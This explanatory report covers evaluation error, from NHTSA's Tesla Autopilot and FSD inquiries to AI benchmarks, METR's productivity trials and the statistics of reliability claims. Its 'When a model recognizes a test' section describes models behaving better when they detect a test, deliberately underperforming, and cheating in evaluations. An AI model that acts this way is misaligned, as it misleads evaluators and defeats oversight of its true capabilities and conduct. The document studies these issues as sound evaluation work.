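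### The review of 956 crashes

In August 2021, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer on, according to AutoInformed. In June 2022, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) describes as a more advanced stage that typically precedes a potential recall.

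For *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and set aside 489, for example because another vehicle was at fault or the data were insufficient. In 211 of the other 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions. In the remaining 111, the car left the road after the driver turned the wheel enough to switch off Autosteer, apparently without realizing it. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part.

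For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could work out how long the hazard had been visible. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 where it was visible for more than ten. In 82% of the 135 crashes with suitable records, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

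In 2017, by contrast, NHTSA had said that most crashes developed too quickly to give drivers much time to react. Part of the difference is that the 2017 review also counted crashes in which another vehicle hit the car. But NHTSA now also had detailed records of many more crashes, and long lapses of attention no longer looked rare. In July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a highway in Warrenton, Virginia, in a fatal crash much like the one in Florida seven years earlier. NHTSA again concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time.

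The drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged. Tesla checked mainly for force on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply without paying attention. The warnings could therefore pass a test of whether they worked as specified, even though the driver wasn't supervising the car.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". Autopilot combined weak driver monitoring with few limits on where it could be used. It also resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering and switched Autosteer off if they persisted. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to trust the system too much, and the IIHS survey of system names supports that concern.

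Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while most other manufacturers rely on customers to report crashes, so Tesla could have more reported crashes without having more crashes. NHTSA acknowledged the difference and said it had relied on the circumstances of the crashes as well as their number. The automatic reports also miss many crashes, because Tesla mostly receives data when an airbag or a similar device goes off, and airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that US police record.

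### The recall and its remedy

NHTSA presented its findings to Tesla in late 2023, and Tesla agreed to a recall. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*, Tesla says it did so to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Tesla had identified nine warranty claims that might be related to the problem.

Tesla also defended Autopilot publicly, saying that "when used properly, it provides safety benefits on all road classes", according to EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further*. But this claim does not settle the main dispute, because NHTSA's complaint was that Autopilot did too little to ensure that drivers used it properly.

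The remedy was a software update that made the warnings larger on some models and suspended Autopilot for a week after repeated strikeouts. It also checked the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on, and near traffic lights and stop signs on ordinary roads. Drivers could choose a setting that turned off both cruise control and Autosteer if they overrode the steering, so the car would slow down noticeably.

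In April 2024, on the day it closed the engineering analysis, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counted 20 further crashes, none with reported injuries. All 20 cars already had the update, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). Nine of the crashes were frontal, six happened in slippery conditions and five followed an accidental override of the steering, so all three kinds of crash continued after the update.

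The 20 crashes prove that the update didn't eliminate the problem, though it may have reduced it. In the year or so to August 2023, NHTSA had placed 216 crashes in the same three categories, or roughly 17 a month. The later 20 occurred in little more than four months, which suggests an improvement, but that count was preliminary and left out cars that hadn't yet received the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update, which would allow a proper comparison.

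NHTSA also ran its own tests of cars with and without the update. When the camera that watches the driver was covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began. The tests don't show what happens when the camera has a clear view, but they suggest that drivers who cover it lose some of the update's benefit, and drivers of older Teslas with no such camera might too. The setting that slows the car after an accidental override was off by default in existing cars, and NHTSA found that drivers could switch it off while driving.

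By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the recalled cars (98.8%) had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure shows how many cars received the software, but not whether drivers then paid more attention. A high completion rate is usually better news in a mechanical recall, because a new part that works will work in every car that gets it. Nobody has published the crash rates that would show whether the software changed drivers' attention.

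Better driver monitoring may not be enough. Missy Cummings, who studies how people use automated systems, told Fortune (2024) that drivers can keep their heads still and their eyes on the road while their minds are "a million miles away".

The inquiry into the remedy still appears to be open. The latest public document in its file seems to be NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024), which gave Tesla more time to answer some of the agency's questions.

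### Glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more advanced Tesla system that also drives on city streets. Despite its name, FSD too requires the driver to keep watching. In mid-2021, Tesla began to remove radar from its driver-assistance systems and rely on cameras alone. It added software to detect when glare, fog or dust impaired the cameras' view. NHTSA opened the inquiry after four crashes in poor visibility, to examine whether this software works.

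By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine FSD crashes in reduced visibility, one of them fatal, and upgraded its inquiry to an engineering analysis. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says that in the crashes it reviewed, the system missed common conditions that impaired its cameras, or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 cars.

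Tesla started work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and the day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it, but Tesla didn't claim that it would have prevented those three. In March, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

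There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. NHTSA (2025) had already opened an audit of Tesla's late crash reports. Tesla blamed the delays on a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed.

In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for its test results in fog, smoke and glare. It also asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considered particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone isn't enough to tell what Tesla's engineers had concluded. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until September 23 to finish answering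 eight of the questions. As of early December, the inquiry doesn't appear to have closed, and there is no sign that it has led to a recall.

Such inquiries can also end in the manufacturer's favour. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a four-year inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it found little danger to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

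### Why crashes per mile mislead

Tesla's main evidence for Autopilot's safety is its own crash rate. According to EV inFocus, Tesla reported one crash for every 4.85 million miles with Autopilot on and one for every 1.4 million miles without it in the last quarter of 2022. Taken at face value, these figures imply that cars crashed about 3.5 times as often per mile without Autopilot as with it.

The two figures cover different kinds of driving. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have no oncoming traffic, few junctions and hardly any pedestrians, so cars crash less often per mile there whoever is steering. In an invented example, suppose that cars crash once every 3 million miles on highways and once every million miles on other roads, and that Autopilot makes no difference on either:

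| | Share of miles on highways | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| With Autopilot | 90% | 2.5 million |
| Without Autopilot | 30% | 1.25 million |

In this example, Autopilot looks twice as safe although it has no effect. The mix of roads alone couldn't produce a ratio above 3 here, so it couldn't explain all of Tesla's 3.5. But drivers can also turn Autopilot off in snow or heavy traffic, which moves some of the most dangerous miles into the group driven without Autopilot.

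The crash rate also measures the driver and the system together. If Autopilot steers towards a barrier and the driver pulls the car back, there is no crash, even though the system failed. A low crash rate could therefore mean that Autopilot rarely makes mistakes, or that drivers catch most of them. Someone deciding whether drivers can safely pay less attention needs to know which is true.

Tesla's published crash rates also leave out many less serious crashes, because they generally count only those in which an airbag or similar device went off. They may miss some very serious crashes too, because a crash can destroy the equipment a car uses to report it, as Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter. If this happens mostly at highway speeds, it lowers Autopilot's apparent crash rate more than that of manual driving.

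Comparing insurance claims avoids some of these problems, because insurers learn about crashes that the car doesn't report. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research group, found that enabling Autopilot on the Model S was associated with 13% fewer collision claims, as Quality Control Systems notes. The institute found no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. Autopilot may well prevent some crashes, but 13% is a much smaller benefit than Tesla's figures suggest.

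NHTSA has asked Tesla for the total miles driven in each mode since July 2024. A fair comparison would also need the road type, weather and car's age, and a great many miles, because serious crashes are rare. Outsiders can't easily study individual crashes instead, because Tesla often treats the details as confidential. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two in which Teslas had been stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had redacted the reasons from the public records. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) again asked how much the public can learn from redacted records, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

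### Waymo's school bus fix

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has had a similar problem with a software fix. In November 2025, it completed an update meant to stop its cars from breaking traffic rules around school buses. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the update had worked. The agency said most of the incidents had happened after the update was complete, according to CBT News.

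Unlike Level 2 systems, Waymo's cars have no driver supervising them, so driver inattention can't explain why the incidents continued. The fault more likely lies in the driving software or in how Waymo tested the fix. Because Waymo operates its own fleet, it can ensure that every car receives an update without relying on owners to install it, but the update may still not fix the problem.

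## Do evaluators also underestimate AI systems?

The errors described so far mostly make AI systems look better than they are, but evaluators also underestimate some systems. These underestimates affect whether the overestimates are systematic, meaning constant or predictable. If evaluators rated half of all systems too high and half too low, and nobody could predict which, subtracting a few points from every score wouldn't make the scores more accurate.

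### How a test can score a system too low

The simplest cause of underestimation is a faulty scoring rule. For example, many of the tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct work, so a model that follows the instructions perfectly still loses points.

Evaluators can also fail to get a model's best work because they give it poor instructions, few tools or little computing time. Researchers call this under-elicitation. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems in October 2026 and had 30 experts grade the anonymized solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself, at a total cost of $36. ProofCouncil, a scaffold that uses Astra as its base model, solved nine for $1,888. With the scaffold, Astra could therefore solve at least two of the three problems it had failed by itself, at about 50 times the total cost.

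The right budget for a test depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models $300 per problem to settle 68 open mathematical problems with computer-checked proofs. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the others scored zero. These scores are a fair estimate of what the models can do with $300 per problem, but a government that wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do with a model needs a test with a much larger budget.

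News of AI solving famous problems can't replace such tests. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because companies rarely disclose how many problems the AI tried and failed to solve. The announcements also often leave out the cost and how much human mathematicians helped.

Models also improve while researchers write up their results, and most outsiders can test only the models that companies have released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump in ability with no lasting change in the rate of progress. That reading no longer fits the data once the company's unreleased models are included.

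### From 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. In July 2025, Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. The best score then was about 5%, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last remaining problem that no model had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

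The two scores come from different versions of the test. After an audit in 2026, Epoch corrected 12 of the problems and removed seven, leaving 43. But these changes can't explain most of the rise. Astra solved about 42 of the 43, so even if all 19 corrected or removed problems count as failures, it solved about 30 of the original 50, or 60%.

The early score was probably about right for its time. When Tier 4 came out, all the models together had solved only three of its problems, and some of those solutions relied on correct but poorly justified assumptions. The mistake was to expect slow progress. An official who relied on the July 2025 score a year later would have badly underestimated what models could do.

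The newer results don't show that the best models are reliable at research mathematics. When Epoch says that AI has solved every Tier 4 problem, it counts a problem as solved if any model has solved it once, which is as lenient as pass@k. Astra's 97.6% is a much stronger result, but it solved only two of the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős.

### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

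In August 2026, Anthropic said in a risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how this differed from a private version that METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

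The numerical difference is tiny, but it matters near a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR (2026) had also criticized Anthropic's previous report, from February, for not adequately supporting its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. The report also didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

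For a separate study, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This figure differs in kind from the one in the August report because hiring and other changes can also speed up progress. METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

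The public evidence supports only a rough estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main analysis of benchmark scores puts the rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR also used internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

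A medical device maker gains from a high score in a product trial, but an AI company that reports on its models' dangerous abilities may face more scrutiny if they score high. Any bias in the company's own assessment could therefore make its models look less capable. Anthropic's wording in August may have been innocent, and the company gave METR the private figures that made the criticism possible.

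Outsiders' forecasts were also too low. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Brinsa reports that in informal polls about their own work, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. They could be partly right even if research overall sped up much less, since a researcher who prepares an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the model to train. But people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them.

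### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best evidence for this, a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

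The researchers measured the effect as a percentage change in the average time per task:

change = (time with AI allowed / time without AI) − 1

They adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks, using the programmers' own forecasts. The table applies the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
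| Forecast by the programmers | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The 95% interval for the measured time runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so AI probably slowed these programmers down, though perhaps only a little. They had done the work themselves, on projects they knew well, and still thought AI had saved them a fifth of their time. Even the low end of the interval is far from that estimate.

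Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. The projects were large and had strict standards, and the experienced programmers already knew much of what the AI had to work out about the code. But the experts' forecasts were for this particular setting, which the researchers had described to them in detail.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. The raw results were in the opposite direction from the first trial's. METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

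METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because the programmers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI.

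Suppose, for example, that a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20 of the 100 hours. If the programmer submits only the six tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no time saved.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) re-analyses the data and finds speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and programmers. The higher figures depend on assumptions that the author chose to favour a large speed-up. A re-analysis also can't include tasks that programmers never submitted.

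People therefore overestimated how much AI helped in the first trial, while the second trial probably underestimated it. By the time METR published the second result, the first was already out of date for the newest tools. Quoting the 19% slowdown in 2026 as a fact about current AI would have been the same mistake as quoting the 5% on FrontierMath.

### When a model recognizes a test

Language models can detect signs that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This can bias results in either direction, depending on how the model's behaviour changes.

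If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, evaluators will overestimate its reliability. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 1% of the cases that it recognizes as tests and 5% of all others, and that it recognizes 80% of test cases. The test will find a violation rate of:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

If the model never mistakes real work for a test, its violation rate in use will be 5%, nearly three times as high.

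If a model performs badly on purpose, evaluators will underestimate its capability and might conclude that it can't do something dangerous when it can. Unlike with under-elicitation, better tools and a larger budget won't necessarily raise the score.

METR looked for deliberate underperformance when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. It had an AI system review the model's written reasoning and concluded that such underperformance was unlikely, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The same review found many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. But GPT-5 is several generations old, and METR expected its method to need considerable work to keep up with more capable models.

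The concern that models behave better during tests is more recent. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to an automated summary by PulseAugur, one of METR's concerns was that evaluation awareness might weaken the tests of the model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developer intended). This concern is a reason to doubt good results on those tests, but it doesn't measure how wrong they are.

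### Too low on capability, too high on reliability?

These cases suggest the hypothesis that evaluators tend to underestimate what the best AI systems can do and overestimate how dependably they do it. If this is right, the errors are systematic even though they go in both directions.

Evaluators who test a model only a few times may underestimate what it can do and overestimate how reliably it does it. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 2% of attempts. An evaluator who makes five attempts has a 90% chance of seeing only failures, and may conclude that the model can't solve it. If the model fails at an easy task in 2% of attempts, the evaluator has the same chance of seeing only successes, and may conclude that the model never fails. Further attempts can only add to the problems that the model has solved at least once and the tasks that it has failed at least once.

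The results from mathematics fit the first half of the hypothesis. Forecasters expected Tier 4 to last much longer than it did, and a costlier scaffold solved problems that GPT-6 Astra had failed to solve by itself. The best evidence for the second half is that agents' consistency has improved much more slowly than their accuracy. METR's time horizons also show how far apart the two can be. METR usually reports a time horizon based on a 50% success rate, but it also publishes one based on 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that the 80% figure is always much shorter and more useful for deciding what to hand over without review. If the 50% figure is six hours and the 80% figure is one hour, for example, a manager who sees only the 50% figure will probably give the model tasks that are too long.

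OpenAI's mass release of mathematical results in October 2026 is a less clear-cut case. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model produced full or partial solutions to 372 of the 4,000 open problems it tried. This was a remarkable display of capability, but the success rate was about 9%, and anyone who relied on the 45% given in an earlier announcement would have expected too much. The results that OpenAI chose to publish were mostly sound, however. By October 10 it had withdrawn only three of them and repaired 14, and 42% came with a complete computer-checked proof.

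Other evidence contradicts the hypothesis. Leaked test questions and staged demonstrations make systems look more capable than they are, and people who took GPT-4's bar exam result as a sign of legal skill also overestimated its capability. Tests that reject correct work make a model look both less capable and less reliable than it is. In METR's first trial, experts and programmers were too optimistic about how useful AI would be, and usefulness depends on both capability and reliability.

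The hypothesis also fits some kinds of AI better than others. A general-purpose language model can do so many things that evaluators are bound to miss some, and its abilities change with each release. A sepsis model does one job, so evaluators have little to miss. Epic did not underestimate either version of its sepsis model. Its figures for the first were far higher than Michigan's, and its figures for the revised model were about right.

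A direct test would have evaluators predict, before a system's release, both the hardest tasks anyone will get it to do in the following year and how often it will fail at ordinary ones. Most existing evidence covers only one of these predictions, and the people who underestimated progress in mathematics weren't necessarily the ones who overestimated how reliable agents were.

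## How much testing does a reliability claim need?

Five successes in a row are only weak evidence of reliability. The number of successes needed depends on the failure rate an evaluator wants to rule out.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

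(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is almost exactly −*p*, so taking logarithms of both sides gives:

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the upper bound is 1%. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, an evaluator needs about 30,000 clean ones, and more if any of them fail:

| Failures seen | Upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
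|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / *n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / *n* | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / *n* | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 / *n* | 105,000 |
| 10 | 17.0 / *n* | 170,000 |

The evaluator has to set the number of trials in advance. If an evaluator plans 30,000 trials but extends the test to 47,000 after seeing one failure, the system gets a second chance to pass. For a system whose true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, this raises the probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

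Many good systems will also fail such a test. A system that fails once in 20,000 trials is twice as good as the claim requires but has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. Even a system ten times as good as required has only a 74% chance.

### The RAND driving study

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organization RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, American traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no deadlier. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

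Some deaths are likely over that distance, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure the death rate to within 20%, and to show that it is 20% lower than for human drivers:

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
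| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The same 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. If driverless cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, proving it would take 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because the calculations treat the human death rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so the standard a driverless car has to beat changes over time.

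Fleets are now much larger. The recent federal inquiry into Waymo's school bus fix covered 2,895 vehicles, and a fleet of that size could drive 275 million miles in about five months at RAND's pace. But those cars are already in public use. Kalra and Paddock argued that developers can't drive enough miles to prove safety before release, and that remains true if most of the miles come afterwards.

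### Software that must almost never fail

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had reached a similar conclusion about software in general. They discuss a common requirement that a critical system in a civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

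They asked what an evaluator with no prior opinion about a program should conclude after *t*₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion, which is about 114,000 years on one machine or 114 years on a thousand.

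Finding and fixing faults during testing improves reliability less and less as testing goes on. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, and the rest take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

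A developer's track record adds some confidence, but not enough. If all of a developer's *n* earlier products met their targets, and the evaluator had no opinion to begin with, the probability that the next product will meet its target is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2), or 92% after ten successes. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Mathematical proofs can help too, but they apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

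In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by the main conclusion of their earlier paper. They objected to readers who had taken a fixed limit from it, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but an evaluator then has to worry more about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the scoring program notices every failure. If the program misses half of them, a test with no recorded failures supports an upper bound of 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

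### Starting from what an evaluator already believes

Most evaluators start with some opinion about how reliable a system is. A Bayesian evaluator assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test and updates these probabilities afterwards. But when failures are very rare, the updated probabilities depend heavily on the starting ones, and hardly anyone can justify a complete set of starting probabilities.

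*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The evaluator states only a belief that they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers." Many sets of starting probabilities are consistent with that statement, and the method finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

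If the test has no failures, the worst case is simple. It puts the 90% on a car that is exactly 100 times safer than human drivers, with failure rate ε, and the other 10% on a car that only just misses the claimed rate *p*. The odds that the car meets the claim are then:

odds after the test = odds before × e^(*n*(*p* − ε))

To be 95% confident, the evaluator needs odds of 19 to 1. Starting at 90% means starting at 9 to 1, so the test only has to multiply the odds by 2.1. To claim that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, that takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. An evaluator who starts at 10% has to multiply the odds by 171:

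| Confidence before the test that the car is 100 times safer | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

RAND's 275 million miles is thus almost exactly what a conservative evaluator would need after starting at 50%.

An evaluator who starts at 90% confidence needs fewer miles only because of that prior belief, since the 69 million miles raise confidence only to 95%. If the evaluator took the 90% from a developer's optimistic simulations and only 50% was justified, the same miles support only 68% confidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, one of the researchers behind this method accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on the confidence an evaluator can justify beforehand.

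The method also requires many more miles after a death. To accept a claim of fewer than about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, an evaluator who initially treated every possible rate as equally likely would require 1.15 billion miles. A conservative evaluator who started with 90% confidence would require 3.88 billion. The conservative evaluator's initial belief allows for a nearly perfect car, and a death is extremely unlikely with such a car, so in the worst case one death removes most of the initial confidence.

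### When trials count for less

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose an evaluator runs an AI agent 100 times on each of 300 tasks and sees no failures in the 30,000 trials. If the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given task, the repeats provide no new information, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.01%. Real agents fall between this extreme and full independence, but the most accurate agent in the Princeton study got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of tasks. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to trials that may not be independent by letting evaluators state how confident they are that one failure makes the next more or less likely.

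The same problem underlies NIST's distinction between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Suppose a model averages 80% on 200 questions, and three-quarters of the variation in its results comes from differences between questions. The margins of error are then:

| | One run per question | Ten runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 200 questions | ±2.8 points | ±0.9 points |
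| Accuracy on all similar questions | ±5.5 points | ±4.9 points |

Repeating the same 200 questions gives a precise estimate of how a system performs on those questions, but only new questions can do much to narrow the margin of error for the wider set they represent. The usual formula for that margin treats a benchmark's questions as a sample. According to NIST, it gives a valid margin for the wider set but too wide a margin for the fixed benchmark.

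The test cases also have to be representative of those in use, an assumption that often fails when medical AI moves to a new hospital. Suppose a system completes 30,000 trials without a failure, but the test leaves out a kind of case that makes up 1% of real use, and the system fails on 5% of those cases. These failures alone produce an overall failure rate of 0.05%, five times the upper bound from the test.

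Software updates make old evidence less useful. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another that is worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a car would need after an update if the old version had driven 69 million miles without a death:

| Confidence that the new version is at least as safe as the old one | Further miles needed without a death |
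|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles the old version needed because the evaluator had a strong prior belief about the old version but has only a comparison for the new one. Even a 1% doubt about the update means the evaluator needs 19 million miles, and AI developers often replace their models every few months.

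Test records can also be too coarse. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that approves or blocks a driverless car's planned moves. In their invented example, it makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, two false alarms and two missed hazards. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake. They show that even an evaluator who tries to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The total number of decisions can mislead too. If only 100 of the 50,000 involved a real hazard, the monitor missed 2% of the hazards, although it was wrong in only 0.008% of its decisions.

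### Correcting a reported failure rate

Suppose a developer reports two failures in 1,000 trials, a rate of 0.2%. From the first table, the upper bound is 6.3 / 1,000, or 0.63%. That covers bad luck in the trial but not bias. If comparable products failed three times as often in use as in their own trials, a cautious buyer would multiply by three:

| | Failure rate | Failures in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
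| Reported by the developer | 0.2% | 20 |
| 95% upper bound | 0.63% | 63 |
| Upper bound, multiplied by three | 1.9% | 190 |

The 1.9% is a figure for planning, such as deciding how many staff should check the output. The most likely failure rate would be nearer 0.6%, three times the reported rate. The 1.9% isn't a 95% bound, because the factor of three is itself uncertain. It may also count some error twice, because if developers tend to publish their luckiest trials, that luck partly explains why comparable products did worse in use.

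A longer trial would reduce only the allowance for luck. With 200 failures in 100,000 trials, the upper bound would fall to about 0.22% and the planning figure to about 0.67%. No amount of similar testing would bring the planning figure below 0.6%.

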